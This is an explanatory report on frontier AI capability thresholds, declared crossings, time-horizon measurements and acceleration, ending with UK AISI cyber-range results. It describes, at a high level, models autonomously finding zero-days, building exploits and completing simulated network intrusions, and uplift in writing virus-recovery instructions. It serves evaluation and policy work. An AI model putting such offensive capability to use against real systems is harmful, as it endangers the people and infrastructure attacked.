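# Is AI crossing dangerous-capability thresholds faster, and what would it take to be ready?

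## What capability thresholds are and which have been declared crossed

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

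A capability threshold, such as Critical, is a level of ability that a developer or government defines in advance as the point where a model needs stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists a dozen companies with policies broadly of this kind, and eight of them set conditions for halting development. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. To judge whether models now reach such thresholds faster than before, and whether defenders can keep up, we first need to know what the thresholds measure.

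Most of the abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and attack. The clearest case is finding software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can write a patch, which fixes it, or an exploit, which is code or a series of steps that uses the flaw to break in. A flaw unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day, and no patch exists to stop an attacker who exploits it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in a supervised test, and OpenAI then had it report the flaws and draft patches for them.

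Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Measuring it takes an experiment, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of leading models and some with the internet alone. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by less than the odds do, so if one person in five succeeded with the internet alone, a little over half would have succeeded with a model. Feasible instructions are also still some way from a finished experiment.

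A token is the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Testers count tokens to measure effort and cost. At the same price per token, a model that needs a quarter as many tokens per attack can attempt four times as many attacks for the same money. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the protections that thresholds trigger depend on users reaching the model through its developer. Users of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's involvement and train it to stop refusing requests.

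### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the mechanism in detail. It starts from severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an area of ability only if a model could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure the ability, the harm was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

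In biology and chemistry, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds addresses the risk of more terror attacks by non-state groups using known agents. The capability that would enable this is giving meaningful help in making such an agent to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background. Testing this directly would be dangerous. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, which people seldom write down, so it tests models on that instead.

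For one of these tests, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures from their own laboratories, introduced errors and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve independent experts then attempted the 156 questions. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached the level. Astra scored 48.4%.

If a model scores past that line, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the results to judge whether the model has reached the level. It can order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The group then recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If the group finds that the model has reached the level, OpenAI can release it only with the safeguards attached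 to that level. These can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, vetting who gets access, and protecting the model from theft.

Testers try to find the most a model can do, using the best tools available and versions of the model that rarely refuse. OpenAI still treats every result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

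### How the three main frameworks differ

OpenAI has two levels: High, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical, for abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 wording, and OpenAI applied the same two cybersecurity conditions to Astra. A "hardened" target has extra defences against attack.

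| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
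| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

For each Critical level, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had specified none at the time and expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was already close to a Critical rating, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Nearly four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer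 training practices.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a similar design but has since moved away from it. Its original policy matched levels of capability to sets of required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, as GovAI recounts. The capability level with the most practical effect covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required the third set of protections, ASL-3. In February 2026, after more than two years with the policy, Anthropic substantially rewrote it, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

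Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for risk reports and their outside review. An appendix of notes now covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy relies less on fixed steps than before and more on a written argument about risk, which is harder to assign a date to.

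Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Level for a point at which a model, without further mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, is the latest found, and it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. DeepMind has tended to define its levels by the harm that would follow. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first biology level if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new levels as an improvement but concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

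Because of these differences, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with what tools offered in 2021, and that baseline stays fixed regardless of how much help rival models already give. An estimate of added harm depends on the model and on other factors, such as how many people would try to cause harm and what else would stop them.

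### The declared crossings

A declared crossing is a developer's statement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer can no longer rule this out. Most of the entries below are of the second kind.

| Date | Developer and model | Level | Basis | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Precaution | Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them |
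| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but chose to act as if it could |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precaution | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the level |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Precaution | Early tests and expert assessments were too strong to rule the level out |
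| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Tests | The model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploits |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Rating in the system card | OpenAI used a dedicated set of tests for this level |

Developers make precautionary declarations because their rules require them to show that a model is below a threshold. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Once tests stop showing that distance, a developer that follows the rule has to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, whether or not it has. OpenAI took the same approach to hacking before it had a model to apply it to. Axios' *New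 OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High, after scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

Astra passed through both stages within a month. OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On August 18 it reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on September 1 it rated Astra Critical. By then its experts had watched the model attack real software under rules that barred them from giving it ideas. The September rating is therefore the one most clearly based on a demonstration. Astra's High rating in biology remained a precaution. The model exceeded the indicative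 threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and it says further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

AI research was the last area in which a threshold was declared crossed. In September OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement. The model's score of 78% fell short of the indicative threshold on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Eleven weeks later OpenAI gave the High rating to Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but not to GPT-6.2 Sol, which it launched the same day (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

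In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind sets these alerts below its Critical Capability Levels to leave itself time to respond, so this was not a declared crossing, though it was the closest DeepMind came to one that year.

### Why the dates are weak evidence of speed

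The table is weak evidence for any trend in the pace of declarations, because it covers only two companies, three domains and four intervals. Leaving out the provisional entry of August 7, the intervals are about two months, seven months, seven months and two and a half months. The short last interval could suggest acceleration, but the first was even shorter.

Comparing crossings within a single domain is cleaner but leaves too few to detect acceleration. Acceleration means that the intervals between crossings get shorter, so detecting it takes at least three crossings on the same scale. OpenAI has only two levels per domain, High and Critical, which give at most one interval. In cybersecurity, that interval is about seven months, or six if measured from the precautionary High rating in February to the precautionary Critical rating on August 7.

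A count of crossings also treats every step between thresholds as equal, although the steps have no common size. Nobody has established how much improvement separates an attack on a reasonably hardened target from zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or whether that distance resembles the one between helping a novice copy a known pathogen and helping an expert design a new one. On the day of its release, Astra was Critical in one domain, High in another and below High in the third.

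Companies also keep changing the definitions. The changelog in Anthropic's February 2026 policy lists a revision on May 14, 2025, about a week before the company turned on the ASL-3 protections. The policy also went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the levels "low" and "medium", stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and made AI self-improvement its own category, so the November 2026 crossing could not have appeared under that name two years earlier.

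The tests also change. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired both automated tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity, because models were scoring near the top of them. The two cybersecurity ratings are therefore based largely on different measurements.

OpenAI acknowledges that its ratings involve judgement, because they reflect a holistic view of all the evidence as well as test results. Small choices can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, which had an indicative threshold of 80%. It had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for most of its newest tests of the Critical level in biology, and it says that setting them is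 difficult.

The timing of a precautionary declaration also depends on the tests. If a test becomes too easy, the developer can no longer use it to rule out a capability level, so the date of the declaration partly reflects when the test stopped being useful. The timing also depends on when the developer has a new model to assess, and perhaps on whether the safeguards are ready, since a company that has already built them gives up less by declaring early.

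Even the best-supported crossing is open to disagreement. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model could use zero-days to break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a browser and an operating system that they considered hardened. The Critical rating depends on what counts as "hardened", and the two groups may have defined it differently.

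## How the speed of progress is measured and what counts as acceleration

METR developed the time horizon, which provides a common scale that declared threshold crossings lack. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is how many months the best models' time horizon takes to double, and acceleration means a shortening doubling time.

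The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code and reading the output.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

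*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and related fields. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A longer one, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

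The researchers first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

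p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. Doubling a task's length always cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, about 45% if b is 0.6. At that value of b, a model with a 10-hour horizon would have a 35% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

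The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 makes the exponential term equal to 1/4, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/b)

If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 10-hour tasks 50% of the time completes 2-hour tasks 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.54 and 0.69. If b is the same for every model, the two horizons must double at the same rate. They nearly did in the 2025 data, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

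Other curves would give a different gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, as in radioactive decay. If so, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

The relevant horizon depends on the use. An attacker who can easily try again may need only occasional success, while one who gets a single chance needs reliability. But retrying helps less than one might expect from the curve. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated attempts could help only with the rest.

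In the last step, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a plot represents exponential growth. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings.

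### Why crossings can speed up at a constant pace

Suppose the doubling time stays at eight months. Going from 1-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks takes three doublings, or 24 months. Going from 8 hours to 15 adds the same seven hours but takes less than one doubling, and later seven-hour steps take even less time.

| Step in time horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a constant 8-month doubling time |
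|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 hours | 3.00 | 24.0 |
| 8 to 15 hours | 0.91 | 7.3 |
| 15 to 22 hours | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 22 to 29 hours | 0.40 | 3.2 |

A developer with thresholds at 8, 15, 22 and 29 hours would wait two years for the first crossing and then declare three more within 15 months. With thresholds at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the same models would cross one every eight months. The seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical ratings in cybersecurity could therefore reflect either a steady or a changing pace of progress. Crossings also become more frequent when more companies adopt thresholds, thresholds cover more domains, or companies release models more often.

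Defenders have less time between crossings in any of these cases, so steady exponential growth is not reassuring. But the distinction matters for planning. At an eight-month doubling time, the horizon grows from eight hours to 64 in 24 months. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same increase takes 12 months, and a defence scheduled using the eight-month figure arrives a year late.

### How to test for a change of pace

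On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against time, acceleration appears as an upward bend. The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

log₂ h = a + s·d + c·max(0, d − k)

Here d is the release date, k is the breakpoint, s is the slope before it, and c is the change in slope after it. If c is zero, the formula reduces to one straight line. If c is positive, the doubling time falls from 1/s to 1/(s + c).

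Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow random scatter. The problem gets worse if the analyst chooses the date of the bend after seeing the data. Searching every possible date tends to pick out the one where chance variation looks most like a bend. An ordinary significance test then overstates the evidence, because it assumes the analyst fixed the date in advance.

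*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) ran such a search and measured how often it goes wrong. It placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale, so that even models that never took the same test could be compared. It used a curve much like METR's, in which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. The best breakpoint for the leading models was April 2024, when their rate of improvement rose from 0.352 capability units a year to 0.689. This 1.95-fold increase just missed the researchers' twofold criterion for an acceleration. By their formula for converting capability into time horizons, the doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

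The error rate is a bigger concern than narrowly missing a round number. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. It was good at detecting real accelerations. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, provided that all models had sped up. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence can then confirm.

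A stricter test is how well each curve predicts results it was not fitted to. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied this test to eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a record, checked its predictions against later releases, then added one more observation and repeated this. Fitting noise in the early data does not improve a curve's score, because that noise does not predict later results. Epoch also decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

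On three of four measures, including METR's time horizons, Epoch AI got the best predictions from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They showed a one-off jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep. A jump brings every later threshold crossing forward by the same amount, while a steeper trend brings each crossing forward by more than the one before. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

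The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

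These results are fairly strong evidence that progress accelerated in 2024, at least in work that software can check. The two analyses are not independent, because Epoch built its index with the method that Ho and colleagues describe, and both draw on much of the same benchmark data. Dividing models by type avoids searching for the best-fitting date, but Epoch already knew how well reasoning models had done when it chose that division.

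### The latest readings

METR's software series shows a similar change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) compares the results from the two sets, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

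| Models released from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using the original results for models from before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In each column the doubling time shortens as the starting date moves later, as it would if progress were accelerating. The measured pace also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new task set cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, with no change in the models. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

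AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons on software tasks since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months AISI estimated in February 2026 for hacking tasks. Adding Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, shortened the software figure to 4.0 months.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and the upper end of the estimate becomes almost arbitrary. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude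 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous leader. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data also fit almost no progress.

In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

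The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, depends less on any single set of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The estimated size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst divides the data, but the pace roughly doubled in both analyses.

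The 14-point trend is a straight line, which means steady exponential growth in the time horizon, because index scores rise roughly in step with its logarithm. On this measure, the pace changed once, in 2024, and then held until at least June 2026, when the data end.

More recent scores are above the trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The trend line gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of ordinary variation. Astra was almost four points above the line when it was released in September. These two high scores could be the start of a second acceleration, or they could just reflect two unusually good models. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, even a doubling of the pace took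 two to three months to detect, and barely three months have passed since Astra's release.

### Objections to time horizons

Critics have questioned whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that reinforcement learning works best under these conditions, so models may improve faster on such tasks than elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than inside Google.

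METR's researchers accept much of this but distinguish how long a model's horizon is from how fast horizons are growing. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or its environment changes. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved on both at a similar rate. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from very different levels. If this holds generally, METR's horizons are a poor guide to how much of a job a model can do, but a better guide to how fast that amount is growing.

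Part of Naam's argument is also about growth, and that part is harder to answer in this way. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons are inferred from Epoch's index because METR's tasks could no longer measure the newest models reliably. METR's November results also show a gap between work that can be checked and work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the tests useful.

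The objection probably applies more to some dangerous capabilities than to others. An exploit either works or fails, and a model can test it within seconds, so much of hacking resembles METR's tasks. Laboratory biology gives slower and less certain feedback.

The human times are another weak point. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintain it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the enlarged set have no valid human time and rely on an expert's figure instead. The shortage is worst among long tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

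Errors of this kind affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the line on the logarithmic plot moves up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

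An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. A comparison in the original study suggests that such effects can be large. For 2024 models, METR's own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, gave about 70. One possible reason is that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which are meant for people who already know the code, are too short, especially for the easier problems.

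Nguyen and Fithian argue that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for a model. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it and compared this with the human times. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Measured horizons can therefore appear to grow faster as they pass through this range, even when the underlying ability grows steadily.

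Their analysis also partly answers this objection. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. This suggests that the flat range did not create the trend, and that the chart tracks progress reliably even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody knows whether the tasks beyond 30 hours will contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

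A horizon also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates on its hacking tasks are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks, and expects that performance would keep improving with more. The newest models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit may understate acceleration as well as ability. But if testers raised the limit with each new model, some of the measured progress would come from higher spending, and an attacker with less money would not benefit from it.

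## The evidence from cybersecurity tests

Testers measure AI's hacking ability with short tasks, simulated networks and real software. They know how long the short tasks take people, so they can estimate how quickly the length of task AI can complete doubles. Simulated networks and real software come closer to what an attacker faces, but their results are harder to compare over time.

### How fast the time horizon for hacking is doubling

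In 2023 the best models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they were completing some that typically require ten years or more, according to AISI. AISI measures the rate of this progress with a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in an isolated target. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest.

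AISI reports the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with that token limit.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year.

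New models may not explain the whole difference between the estimates. If both had started in late 2024, the horizon would have had to double nearly twice between November and February. More likely, the November estimate also included earlier years, when growth was slower.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. At the February pace, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 40 minutes by April. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

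The two models failed so few tasks that AISI cannot say how far above the trend they are. The longest task in its tests takes an expert 12 hours. AISI also leaves open whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that range does not account for uncertainty from the tasks. AISI has few measurements of how long people take on the six longest tasks, and a different six long tasks might have been easier or harder for AI.

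Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, found similar growth rates on different tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the group applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. By early 2026, it was about three hours for the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

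The estimated horizons are much less stable than the estimated growth rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an estimate from June 2025, before Peters founded Lyptus. It put the doubling time at about five months, close to the later figure, but the best models' horizon at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would mean a doubling every seven weeks. A change of method explains the jump better, since the earlier study gave models a single attempt and took its tasks from five existing benchmarks.

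Measured horizons also depend heavily on the token budget. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a 5.7-month doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

Lyptus's researchers think this suggests they are underestimating the pace, which fits AISI's finding that newer models gain the most from extra tokens.

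### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must attack from start to finish. It tests whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over many steps, abilities that short tasks mostly do not test.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

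The range was an easy target in several ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview at first failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which became the first to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

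With only ten attempts per version, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result needs less statistical care because one completed run proves that a model can do it. AISI adds that a later version of the same model can noticeably shift its estimates, so a trend plotted by release date can miss some progress.

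### Zero Energy

By spring 2026, AISI had concluded that undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

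AISI put a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI gave each model the single goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems, with no hints about how to do it.

It tested three OpenAI models and published the results on December 1, 2026. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

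| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

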